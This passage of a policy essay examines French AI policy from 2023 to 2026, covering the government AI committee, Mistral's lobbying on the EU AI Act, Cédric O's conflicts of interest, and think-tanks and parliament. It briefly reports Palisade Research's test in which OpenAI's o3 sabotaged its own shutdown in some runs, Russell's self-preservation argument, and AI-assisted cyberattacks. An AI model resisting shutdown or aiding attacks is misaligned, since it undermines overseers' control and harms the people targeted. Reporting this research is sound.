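PauseAI France, a campaign group, was also preparing a reply to the committee, according to a comment by one of its members under *Introduction to French AI Policy*. The resulting counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), plays on the title of the committee's report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*. Fourteen experts and five organisations supported it. Nearly as many experts backed the counter-report as sat on the committee, so the committee cannot have spoken for everyone in France who knew the subject, though this doesn't show who was right. It is fairer to criticise the committee for not planning for the dangers of more capable systems than for ignoring advanced AI altogether, because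 the section that Philippon overlooked shows that it expected such systems.

### What the co-chairs told parliament

Bouverot and Aghion appeared before OPECST on 26 March 2024, about two weeks after delivering the report. The hearing lasted an hour and a half, and neither mentioned weapons, loss of control or existential risk, even to dismiss them.

Bouverot said that AI, like any technology, carried risks, particularly "societal and environmental" ones. She wanted France to examine them early, because people had understood the harm done by social networks too late. Aghion named two fears, mass unemployment and the concentration of power and wealth in a few hands. He also told the members that AI can improve itself, which he presented as a reason to expect more innovation and growth. Safety researchers worry about self-improvement because a system that speeds up its own development could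 become more capable faster than people can check it.

The members of parliament hardly pressed the co-chairs. Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who presided over OPECST, opened by asking for less science fiction and more action, giving mass unemployment and miraculous growth as examples of fantasy. Senator Sylvie Vermeillet asked about deepfakes, fraud and the division between civilian and military research. Bouverot answered on deepfakes, citing watermarks, penalties and public education, and mentioned a new institute on AI and society at the ENS and Université Paris Dauphine. Neither co-chair answered Senator Pascale Gruny's question about how local authorities, already suffering regular cyberattacks, could protect themselves.

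Parliament had a good opportunity to ask what "vigilance" meant, but nobody did. The co-chairs can't fairly be blamed for every subject that didn't come up in ninety minutes, especially when so many questions were about money, schools and health.

### The weapons claim after 2024

AI developers were among the first to stop making claims like the committee's. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the model's system card, which describes its testing, Anthropic reported a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. OpenAI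 took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

A company may gain from making its product sound powerful, and these plans, like those in the RAND study, existed only on paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in a real laboratory, is therefore especially useful. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic code. Half could use language models and half could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the language-model group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference of one person.

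This is the best evidence in the committee's favour, and the models were much stronger than those RAND tested. But so few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a difference in completion. The novices with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists or models released since.

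The committee's claim about biological weapons was sound for the models of 2023. By May 2025, it was probably no longer true as a comparison of written plans. It was not clearly false for novices doing the physical work with mid-2025 models, but an official who repeated it without a date would have misled people.

### The cyber claim after 2024

In December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until that year) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AI models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from less than 9 per cent in late 2023. During 2025 it also tested the first model able to complete a task that would normally require more than ten years of experience. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in three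 of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

Attackers had already begun to use such abilities. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group succeeded in a few cases. This is Anthropic's own account, and it concerns spies rather than the criminals the committee had in mind.

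AI has also helped defenders. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them.

The committee's prediction may still hold, since none of this proves that the balance has shifted permanently. But its claim that nothing suggested such a shift is no longer true. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a patch protects a system only once someone installs it. Large software companies can probably keep up, but the small town halls that Gruny asked about will find it much harder.

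## How did Mistral and other companies influence policy?

While the committee was meeting at the Collège de France in the autumn of 2023, two of its members were also trying to keep general-purpose AI models out of the European Union's AI Act. They were Arthur Mensch, who ran Mistral, and Cédric O, the former digital minister, who advised the company on public affairs. By November the French government was asking for nearly the same thing, so the Act is the best place to look for a company's influence on French policy.

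### The fight over foundation models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. Its draft set rules according to what people used AI for, so software that screens job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter almost none. A general-purpose model, then called a foundation model, can do both jobs. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that these models are hard to fit into product-safety law because that law starts from a product's intended purpose, and a foundation model doesn't have one.

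On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament voted for rules that would require developers of any foundation model, open-weight or not, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to reduce them with help from independent experts. Developers would also have to document their models, enter them in a European database and, if the models generated content, publish a summary of the copyrighted works used in training.

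Mistral was seven weeks old and had just raised €105 million. On 30 June, more than 150 executives from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Siemens warned in an open letter that Parliament's text would harm European competitiveness. O helped to organise the letter.

Mensch objected to regulating models in principle. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that in early October he compared Mistral's models to a programming language, which people can use to write good software or malware. He thought the companies that build applications should make them safe. By then, negotiators in Brussels were discussing tiers, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Mistral opposed this too. According to the news digest Best of AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, considered tiers a fair compromise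 because they would spare smaller models.

On 30 October, the economy ministers of France, Germany and Italy met in Rome to discuss AI. At a meeting on 10 November, diplomats from the three countries rejected binding rules for foundation models of any size, and Parliament's representatives walked out. Mensch restated his case in a text that Willison (2023) quoted on 16 November. He argued that nobody regulates the C programming language even though criminals write malware in it, and that nothing in the behaviour of language models justified treating them differently.

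The three governments' joint paper leaked two days later. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that they wanted codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, companies would choose whether to sign, but signatories would have to comply. Developers would publish "model cards", which describe a model and how well it works. Reuters reported that the governments wanted both small and large developers to make commitments. According to TechInformed, they also opposed "un-tested norms" and said the danger lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

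Mensch also made that last argument. His text of 16 November can't have been the source, since three governments don't negotiate a joint paper in two days. It was also the Commission's original approach from 2021.

Critics replied quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* presumed that the three governments wanted to protect Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha. It also pointed out that companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models, so a model can itself be a product. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think-tank, objected that smaller businesses using AI would bear the legal duties while a few large developers regulated themselves.

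Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Three days later, in Toulouse, Macron complained that Europe was about to regulate things it would no longer produce or invent, and French officials spent the next weeks seeking changes. Four member states with more than 35 per cent of the Union's population can stop a law of this kind. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 per cent, so they needed only one more country to block the Act. But Germany and Italy accepted the text. France held out longest, partly because its officials feared that companies would have to reveal trade secrets when they summarised their training data. On 2 February 2024, France joined the other 26 governments in approving the Act, saying it would watch how the Commission applied it.

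Pouget (2024) writes in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France "almost sank" the Act. That seems fair for November, though by late January France no longer had the votes to block it.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with duties | All foundation models | All foundation models, under codes of conduct | All general-purpose models, with more duties for the most capable |
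| Main duties | Reduce foreseeable risks, document and register the model | Publish model cards | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise training data; for the most capable, also test for and reduce systemic risks |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

France got less than it had asked for. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, but the duties also bind those who refuse to sign it. Mistral still did much better than under the June text, because the deal exempted most models from the duty to assess and reduce risks. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, criticised that result a few days later and argued that every foundation model should have to undergo adversarial testing.

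### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The final Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free, open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, mention loss of human control and help with biological and chemical weapons. European law therefore required Mistral to take seriously the dangers that the committee was calling hypothetical.

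The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (additions or multiplications) to train it. Researchers usually estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. They use six because the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The largest version of Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 operations, about a twelfth of the threshold.

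A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is less capable than expected for one above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The developer then has to test the model, including adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. O wrongly told deputies in May 2026 that companies above the threshold must request authorisation, when notifying the Commission is enough.

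None of the models Mistral had released by the December deal came close to 10^25 training operations. Its best, Mixtral 8x7B, used about 13 billion parameters for each token, so Mistral would have had to train it on nearly 130 trillion tokens to reach that number.

Mistral Large, released in February 2024, is a harder case because nobody outside the company can say whether its training crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates about 1.1 × 10^25. Mistral published neither the model's size nor the amount of training data, so any estimate has to start from cost. Mensch said training cost less than €20 million, or roughly $22 million. At $2 an hour for each H100 chip, that would buy 11 million hours. An H100 can theoretically perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses about a third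 of that, which gives roughly 1.2 × 10^25 operations. At $3 an hour, the total falls to 0.8 × 10^25, and the extra duties would not apply to Mistral Large.

The uncertainty made little practical difference, because the duties only began to apply in August 2025 and Mistral had trained larger models by then. Mistral had also grown used to the law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in March 2025 that Mensch considered the Act premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem. In July 2025, Mensch and other executives asked for a two-year delay to the Act. A week later, Mistral said it would sign the code of practice, which Meta refused to sign.

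The best evidence of what compliance costs is Mensch's testimony to a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence in May 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records him saying that five of Mistral's roughly 1,000 employees work on compliance, and that they also handle data protection and copyright. He called this tiresome but manageable, and argued that it would frighten someone starting a company today. That may be true, but a start-up that trains a model with 10^25 operations must first spend millions of euros on chips, so it can probably afford legal help.

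### Cédric O's two roles

O left the government on 20 May 2022. For three years after leaving office, a French minister must ask the HATVP, the state's ethics authority, before taking paid work in a company. In June 2022 it allowed O to set up a consulting business under conditions that appear in the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022):

- He could not work for or invest in a company that he had supervised, signed contracts with or formally advised the state about in the previous three years.
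- He could not work for or lobby the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local authorities and digital affairs until 20 May 2025.
- He could not approach ministers who had served in government with him, or certain former advisers who still held public posts, until three years after they had stopped working together.

The authority also suggested, but did not require, that he consult it again before taking on a digital company as a client or buying shares in one.

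O's consulting company, Nopeunteo, dates from July 2022, and he is its only shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). That autumn he asked to join the board of Atos, a large French computer services company. The HATVP refused because his office had given opinions on state subsidies to Atos for quantum computing, 5G and cloud services, according to its *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022). He therefore risked unlawfully taking an interest in a company he had dealt with as minister, an offence that carries up to three years in prison.

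That problem did not arise with Mistral, which didn't exist until eleven months after O left office. He told the inquiry that he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through Nopeunteo in April 2023, and was its public affairs adviser until February 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). In October 2023 he also asked to join the board of Artefact, a data and AI consultancy (HATVP, 2023). A biography from the PRAIRIE Institute lists him as a member of that board and a non-executive co-founder of Mistral.

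The conditions left two large gaps. They did not restrict lobbying of the European Commission, the European Parliament or other governments, so O was free to campaign against the AI Act in Brussels. They also covered only his private business. O could not approach Élisabeth Borne on Mistral's behalf before May 2025 because they had served in government together, but she had appointed him to the committee. His seat probably didn't breach the conditions, because members sat in a personal capacity. He therefore held shares in Mistral while advising ministers he could not lobby for the company.

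Electron Libre reported in June 2024 that the authority had opened a file on O, which is not a finding of wrongdoing. In February 2026, at a hearing on the reappointment of the authority's president, Jean Maïa, the deputy Philippe Latombe raised a case that matches O's, without naming him. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Latombe describes a former digital minister who became a shareholder and adviser of a well-known French AI company and lobbied European institutions for it. He said that decisions like this one could seem too permissive, and he worried that former ministers might use privileged information. Maïa answered that the authority forbids fewer than 10 per cent of moves to the private sector and attaches conditions to 75 per cent. He conceded that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its conditions, and said it had adopted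 a plan to monitor compliance more closely.

Three months later, Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy leading the inquiry, suggested to O that his view of the AI Act had changed as he moved from government to Mistral. O replied under oath that it had not changed "one iota" and that he had always thought Europe too fearful of innovation. He said the rules he disliked entered the negotiations in September 2023, long after he had left government.

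The date is wrong, since Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models that June. French officials had also circulated a draft in May 2022, while O was minister and France chaired the Council of the European Union, that would have applied some of the Act's requirements to general-purpose AI. A country chairing the Council is supposed to look for compromises, so the draft doesn't prove that O supported such rules. He may well have been consistent, and he told the inquiry that he wanted strict rules for AI products aimed at children, which his new company makes. But he still had a conflict of interest, because he stood to gain if Mistral grew, whether or not he believed what he was saying.

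### The Microsoft partnership

On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after France dropped its objections to the EU AI Act, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft invested €15 million, which would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round, and agreed to offer Mistral's models on Azure, its cloud service. Mistral released Mistral Large the same day but did not publish the model's weights.

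French officials had defended light rules partly because Europe needed a company that could compete with the large American ones. Mistral's open-weight models were supposed to show what such a company could offer, but Mistral was now selling its best model as a closed product through one of those American companies. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, said that Mistral's story seemed to have been a front for American lobbying and that regulators had been tricked.

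She was right to be annoyed, but Microsoft did not buy control. Investors had recently valued Mistral at about €2 billion, so Microsoft's €15 million investment was worth less than 1 per cent of the company. The British competition authority concluded in May 2024 that the deal did not give Microsoft enough influence to justify a merger investigation. As a young company, Mistral also needed customers, and many large European ones already used Azure. Whether Mistral misled anyone depends on when its talks with Microsoft began. If they had begun by November, legislators should have known about them while discussing Europe's independence.

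Mensch was also in an odd position on the committee, whose report, published two weeks after the announcement, warned about Microsoft's investments in other AI companies.

### Did Mistral change the government's mind?

Besides Mistral's two seats on the committee, the company had a financial connection to the French state, which owned part of it. The state's investment bank, Bpifrance, took part in Mistral's first two funding rounds, for amounts that Electron Libre says remain confidential. The state would therefore profit if Mistral, a developer of foundation models, did well, while French diplomats were arguing about the rules for those models.

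The case for Mistral's influence rests on timing and on how similar its arguments were to the government's. France turned against binding rules after Mistral was founded, and Mistral was the French company with the most to lose from them. No public document shows Mistral drafting the French position or a minister changing his mind after talking to Arthur Mensch, its chief executive.

But France had other reasons to take this position. Pouget notes that Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, five years before Mistral was founded, and that he wanted Europe to depend less on the United States and China. Italy also signed the joint paper, though it had no comparable company to protect. And the DGE, which promotes the competitiveness of French firms, would probably have disliked Parliament's text even without lobbying.

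Mistral probably influenced policy mainly by giving ministers a concrete example. Before 2023, French ministers who opposed rules for powerful models were defending companies that might exist one day. Afterwards, they could point to a company in Paris with famous researchers and American investors, and say that EU rules were about to hurt it. Lobbying made the example more prominent, but I expect ministers would have found it without help.

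### LeCun and Mensch on catastrophic risk

Yann LeCun bases his case against catastrophic risk on the limits of current technology. In his view, learning to predict text doesn't give large language models a real understanding of the physical world, lasting memory or the ability to plan. He has said that a house cat understands the world better. He thinks human-level AI will require designs that nobody has invented yet, not just bigger language models, and that writing safety rules for it now is like writing rules for jet airliners in 1925.

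He also argues that intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate. Humans compete for power because they evolved as social animals, whereas a machine would have only the goals its designers gave it, including limits on its behaviour. He thinks it is more dangerous for a few companies to control everyone's AI, so he supports open-weight models.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered the point about domination in a public debate with LeCun in 2019. He argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Almost any goal gives a capable machine some reason to protect itself and gather resources. LeCun replied that designers would add goals that prevent this. But they would have to get those goals right, and they haven't always done so with much simpler ones. In 2025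 the American group Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down, and in 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown anyway. The test was artificial and put nobody in danger, but o3's designers had not intended that behaviour.

LeCun may still be right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, but his more specific predictions have a mixed record. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models could answer that question correctly. More importantly for policy, his argument doesn't cover misuse, because people can misuse a model that doesn't match humans at everything.

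Mensch has been less interested in theory. He told the New York Times in April 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, was about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. He makes a more serious argument when he compares AI to programming languages. He argues that a language is useful for almost everything, so restricting it would do far more harm than good, and that the police can go after the people who write malware.

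The comparison with programming languages is flawed because a language model can supply the knowledge a criminal needs to write malware. A criminal using a programming language must already have that knowledge. Leaving safety to application developers doesn't solve this problem, because someone can download an open-weight model and use it without any application. Verfassungsblog points out that every product built on a model may inherit its weaknesses.

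Mensch accused an American competitor of "marketing of fear" in his 2026 testimony, when asked about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. He said that cyber abilities had been rising predictably in every company's models for six months, and that Mistral's own models could find all the vulnerabilities that people credited to Mythos.

The British AI Security Institute had tested Mythos independently, so fear of it was not only marketing, though Anthropic does profit from a reputation for building powerful models. Mensch gave no test results to support his claim about Mistral's models, and finding a flaw is much easier once someone has announced that it exists. If he is right, attackers have many more models to choose from. Mensch concluded instead that France must control such technology itself and could not let an American model scan its army's code.

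O also told the inquiry that the law doesn't regulate hammers but forbids hitting people with them, a related argument he borrowed from Luc Julia, another member of the committee. Chatelain replied that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike. She was thinking of the algorithms that choose what people see on social networks, but her point applies even more strongly to AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal.

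### Other companies' routes to government

Google and Meta each had an employee on the committee, but their laboratories tied them more closely to France. Meta opened its Paris AI laboratory in 2015, and Google's Paris researchers later became part of Google DeepMind. Both companies trained people who went on to lead French AI: Mensch came from DeepMind, and his co-founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta. A French minister seeking advice from the country's best-known AI researchers was therefore quite likely to meet a current or former employee of an American company. OpenAI took a more direct approach, opening a Paris office that focused mainly on policy, according to *Introduction to French AI Policy*.

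Hugging Face, which three Frenchmen founded in New York in 2016, runs the website where most developers share open-weight models. It worked with the French state through public research, leading the 2022 training of BLOOM, a large multilingual model, on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM gave French officials a practical example of open AI a year before Mistral existed. That example may have mattered more than the company's lobbying, since Lucie Philippon wrote under her *Introduction to French AI Policy* that she had mostly not heard of Hugging Face taking specific action on French policy.

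Kyutai is a non-profit laboratory that publishes its research and models. Telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, shipping head Rodolphe Saadé of CMA CGM and former Google head Eric Schmidt launched it in November 2023 with nearly €300 million. Kyutai had little need to lobby because its backers were already well connected. Niel founded the Paris start-up campus Station F, whose director, Roxanne Varza, became one of the summit's envoys. He had also invested in Mistral, and CMA CGM became a Mistral customer.

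LightOn, another Paris developer, makes models for large organisations, and its customers include public authorities. Like Mistral, it had a commercial interest in the state buying French software, but it was much less well known.

The start-ups that test AI models had different interests. Giskard checks models for bias and legal compliance, while PRISM Eval, founded in 2024, studies how their behaviour can go wrong. Strict testing rules would bring both companies customers, so they would have been natural allies for anyone in government who wanted such rules. But both were tiny, and neither had a seat on the committee.

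Defence companies could mostly ignore the argument over the Act, because it does not apply to military uses of AI. They reached the government through procurement. In 2022 the armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement worth up to €240 million with Preligens, which analyses satellite images. Safran, an aerospace group part-owned by the French state, bought the company two years later. Helsing, a German firm with a Paris office, develops AI for drones and combat aircraft, and announced a partnership with Mistral at the Paris summit. *Introduction to French AI Policy* credits both firms with influence on France's position on military AI, but doesn't describe any specific decision they changed.

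### Mistral in 2026

Mensch told the inquiry in May 2026 that Mistral was worth €12 billion and aimed for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. It was spending €1 billion a year on research and development. About 30 per cent of its sales were in France and 75 per cent in Europe as a whole. He estimated that public bodies accounted for 20 per cent of software revenue, and French public bodies for 10 per cent. The French bodies include the state's digital directorate, the national employment service and the armed forces ministry.

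Mistral now has more access to the state as a supplier than it ever had through a committee. It also asks for less say over how the state uses its products than some competitors do. Mensch said Mistral would explain to the army how reliable its tools are, but had no democratic legitimacy to tell the army what it could do with them. He wanted public buyers to spend more of their money with European AI companies. He opposed using regulation to protect those companies because American firms have far more lobbyists in Brussels and usually win.

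LeCun has now founded his own company. O told the inquiry that LeCun had raised €1 billion for it within a few weeks, based on an idea. He expected LeCun to need €15 billion next time and saw few investors in Europe who could provide it.

Mistral has the same difficulty. Mensch said that venture capital funds own less than 30 per cent of the company and that the American ones take part of their profits home. He said he would gladly have taken European money but could not find enough. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML eased the shortage in September 2025, when it invested €1.3 billion and became a major shareholder. Mistral also has a small stake in Campus IA, a planned data centre east of Paris whose backers include the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. When Chatelain asked whether Americans could buy Mistral, Mensch said that people sometimes ask but the company refuses because it wants to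 stay independent and eventually list on a stock exchange.

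## What influence did think-tanks, safety groups and parliament have?

Companies such as Mistral could reach the French government as employers, as suppliers and through seats on the committee. Think-tanks and campaigners mostly had only their arguments, and members of parliament had limited power over AI. The AI Act is a European regulation, so it applies in France without a vote of the French parliament. Parliament votes on the budget, but the government decides how to spend the France 2030 money, and summits are largely the President's responsibility.

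### Institut Montaigne and The Future Society

Few think-tanks influence French AI policy, according to *Introduction to French AI Policy*, and the leading one is Institut Montaigne. Claude Bébéar, who built up the insurer AXA, founded it in 2000. It has several dozen staff, and contributions from well over a hundred companies fund it.

The institute's best route to the government was through people it had worked with. In 2020 Anne Bouverot co-chaired its working group on algorithmic bias, which proposed that developers test algorithms for discrimination much as drug makers test for side effects. Three years later Élisabeth Borne made her co-chair of the committee, where bias was still one of her main worries. Gilles Babinet, another committee member, advised the institute on digital questions. These ties don't prove that the institute shaped their views, since Bouverot may have joined the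 working group because she already cared about bias. But a think-tank has much less need to lobby when ministers later appoint people from its working groups.

In April 2023, Institut Montaigne analyst Milo Rignell argued that France and Europe should invest in making powerful AI systems safe and reliable, and that they could gain commercially by doing so. The French government announced its AI evaluation centre thirteen months later, in the week of the Seoul summit. Other governments were promoting their safety institutes that week, which would be enough to explain the announcement without any influence from the think-tank. Officials did not adopt Institut Montaigne's proposal for a single French AI authority.

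The Future Society takes catastrophic risk more seriously but has fewer ties to France. Nicolas Miailhe, a Frenchman, started it at Harvard in 2014, and it became a non-profit with a small staff in the United States and Europe, funded mostly by philanthropic grants. *Introduction to French AI Policy* credits it with some influence in France but says the country is not its priority. In September 2023 it proposed that the AI Act place heavier duties on more capable models. The final Act does that, but negotiators had several such proposals to consider.

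The group's clearest link to French policy is a public consultation that it helped run for the summit's organisers in autumn 2024. It worked with French partners, including the university Sciences Po, and more than 10,000 people took part. This gave a group worried about catastrophic risk an official role before the summit, although that role was to collect other people's opinions.

### Ifri's case for binding rules

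The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) is a non-profit foundation that Thierry de Montbrial has run since 1979. It has several dozen staff and takes money from companies and the state. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, director of its technology centre, argued in *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (February 2025) that France should use the summit to move from declarations to binding commitments.

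She notes that AI companies work across borders, so a country with weak rules can undermine everyone else's. Governments have responded by opening talks in many forums at once, which lets each government favour the one whose rules suit it best. Seven countries take part in all the initiatives she counts, and 119 take part in none.

Technical committees then settle much of what the rules mean. If European law requires an AI system to be "robust", a committee has to define robustness in terms an engineer can test. De Roucy-Rochegonde points out that in 2022 Huawei employees led the Irish and Austrian delegations to the international committee on AI standards, and Microsoft employees led the British and German ones.

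She considers three models for a world body:

- A research centre like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would make scientists less dependent on large companies, but it couldn't check what those companies do.
- A panel like the IPCC could summarise the science, but it would have no power to give instructions.
- An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency comes closest to what she wants. That agency opened in 1957, though, and could not monitor nuclear programmes effectively until the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970.

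She concludes that states should agree on rules, verification and penalties before they design an agency. This is a good objection to most plans for a world AI organisation, including the committee's, because an agency without a treaty cannot make states comply.

De Roucy-Rochegonde thinks large technology companies talk about human extinction to draw attention away from copyright, tax and other present problems. But she warns that AI could help terrorists make new chemical or biological agents, and that anyone, including malicious users, can use powerful open-weight models. She was more worried about both dangers than the committee had been a year earlier.

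Her suspicion of the companies rests partly on a mistake. She writes that technology leaders called for a moratorium in an open letter of May 2023 so that they could catch up with their rivals. Like the committee, she confuses the extinction declaration of May with the pause letter of March, which the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign. Some companies may profit from talk of distant dangers, but Meta and Mistral profited from denying them, and neither fact is much evidence of how large the dangers are.

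She recommends seeking an "AI Paris Agreement" with penalties for countries that break it, and setting up an international body to coordinate existing initiatives, but she gives France no list of instructions. She also writes that France claimed to defend innovation during the AI Act negotiations when it really wanted to help Mistral grow. She cites no document for this, so it is informed opinion, not new evidence of Mistral's influence.

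The study came out too late to change an agenda that working groups had been meeting on since the summer, and the summit produced no binding agreement. Ifri did have access to the presidency, but in one case, at least, the information went from the Élysée to the think-tank. De Roucy-Rochegonde interviewed one of Macron's advisers about a planned foundation for open digital resources, and reports that the foundation was also meant to stop China from monopolising help for poorer countries that want to develop AI.

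### CeSIA, SaferAI and Pause IA

Three French groups focused mainly on catastrophic risk. One of them, CeSIA (the French Center for AI Safety), grew out of EffiSciences, an association founded by students of the écoles normales supérieures to steer young scientists towards research on major risks. EffiSciences ran short, intensive AI safety training camps, which groups in other countries copied. CeSIA became a separate organisation in 2024 and relies mainly on philanthropic grants. It teaches, briefs officials and does some technical research. Its main technical publication before the summit was BELLS, a benchmark for monitoring tools meant to catch a language model's harmful or faulty outputs.

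SaferAI, which Siméon Campos founded in 2023, also relies on grants and had fewer than ten staff before the summit. It studies how companies manage risk, and in October 2024 it graded the leading AI developers on this, giving Mistral one of the lowest marks. It also helps write the European standards that will support the AI Act. This work is slow and tedious but sensible for a small group, because a few people who know the subject can sit on the committees beside the Microsoft and Huawei employees whom de Roucy-Rochegonde describes.

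Pause IA is the mostly volunteer French branch of PauseAI, an international movement that wants governments to halt development of the most powerful models until developers can show that those models are safe. Pause IA's main publication before the summit was the counter-report to the committee.

No French decision before February 2025 can be traced to think-tanks, safety groups or parliament. At least one person from these circles, Lucie Philippon, who wrote *Introduction to French AI Policy*, had been working with the government on AI governance since January 2024. A single junior adviser can explain an argument to colleagues but can do little to change the President's mind.

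### Were there really only twenty people?

In mid-2024 Philippon estimated that the French AI safety community had about 20 members. She also wrongly described CeSIA as the only organisation with a strong focus on reducing AI risk. SaferAI was already a year old, and a member of PauseAI France commented on her post.

The number is more accurate. When CeSIA introduced itself to an international audience in December 2024, it had eight employees and three freelancers. Including SaferAI's staff and the handful of people at PRISM Eval, the testing start-up that Miailhe co-founded after The Future Society, slightly more than twenty people earned their living from this work. The estimate is much too low if it is meant to include volunteers, students who had attended a training camp, or university researchers who study the reliability of AI without calling it safety. For comparison, the British AI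 Security Institute alone had more than a hundred technical staff by 2025.

Nobody seems to have published a count since then, but the French groups have become better at finding allies. In September 2025, CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country should allow. More than 200 well-known people signed the call, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. If a campaign of that size had taken place before the Paris summit, the organisers would have found it hard to overlook.

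### Parliament's first two reports

Two groups of parliamentarians advised the government on AI in the weeks before the committee delivered its report. The Commission supérieure du numérique et des postes (CSNP), made up mostly of deputies and senators, advises on digital and postal policy. Its working group under the deputy Mireille Clapot produced 30 recommendations, which appear in the CSNP's *Avis n° 2024-01 du 17 janvier 2024* (2024).

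The members made some quite ambitious proposals, including an international treaty on AI, like those that govern the sea and airspace, and an independent French authority for AI. They also liked an Israeli rule under which a foreign company that buys a start-up must repay nearly three times the public aid the start-up received. They thought the compromise on the AI Act looked balanced, at a time when French officials were still trying to change it. France accepted the Act two weeks later, much more likely because it had run out of allies than because of the members' advisory opinion.

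The members, parliament's own specialists in digital policy, worried about jobs, children's cognitive development, the environment and unequal access to technology, but did not mention existential risk. They also wrote that France would need to transpose the AI Act by 2025, although a European regulation, unlike a directive, needs no transposition.

The National Assembly's law committee had started earlier, setting up an inquiry in May 2023, shortly after the Italian data protection authority had blocked ChatGPT for four weeks. The two deputies in charge were Philippe Pradal, from Macron's majority, and Stéphane Rambaud, from the far-right National Rally. In February 2024, their report *Les défis de l'intelligence artificielle générative* made 33 recommendations on subjects such as deepfakes, legal liability and the use of chatbots by public services. It also proposed an "Airbus" of generative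 AI, which a group of willing European countries would build together.

They listed six risks to individuals, such as errors and breaches of privacy, and six to society, such as misuse and discrimination. Neither list included loss of control, and they did not recommend tests of dangerous capabilities. This is partly because the law committee deals with rights and criminal law.

Pradal and Rambaud wanted to turn the CNIL into a high authority that would also oversee generative AI. The CSNP's members had heard from people who preferred a new body because they feared the CNIL would become too powerful. Parliament therefore gave the government two different answers within a month, which made it easier for the government not to follow either.

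### Whom the parliamentarians heard

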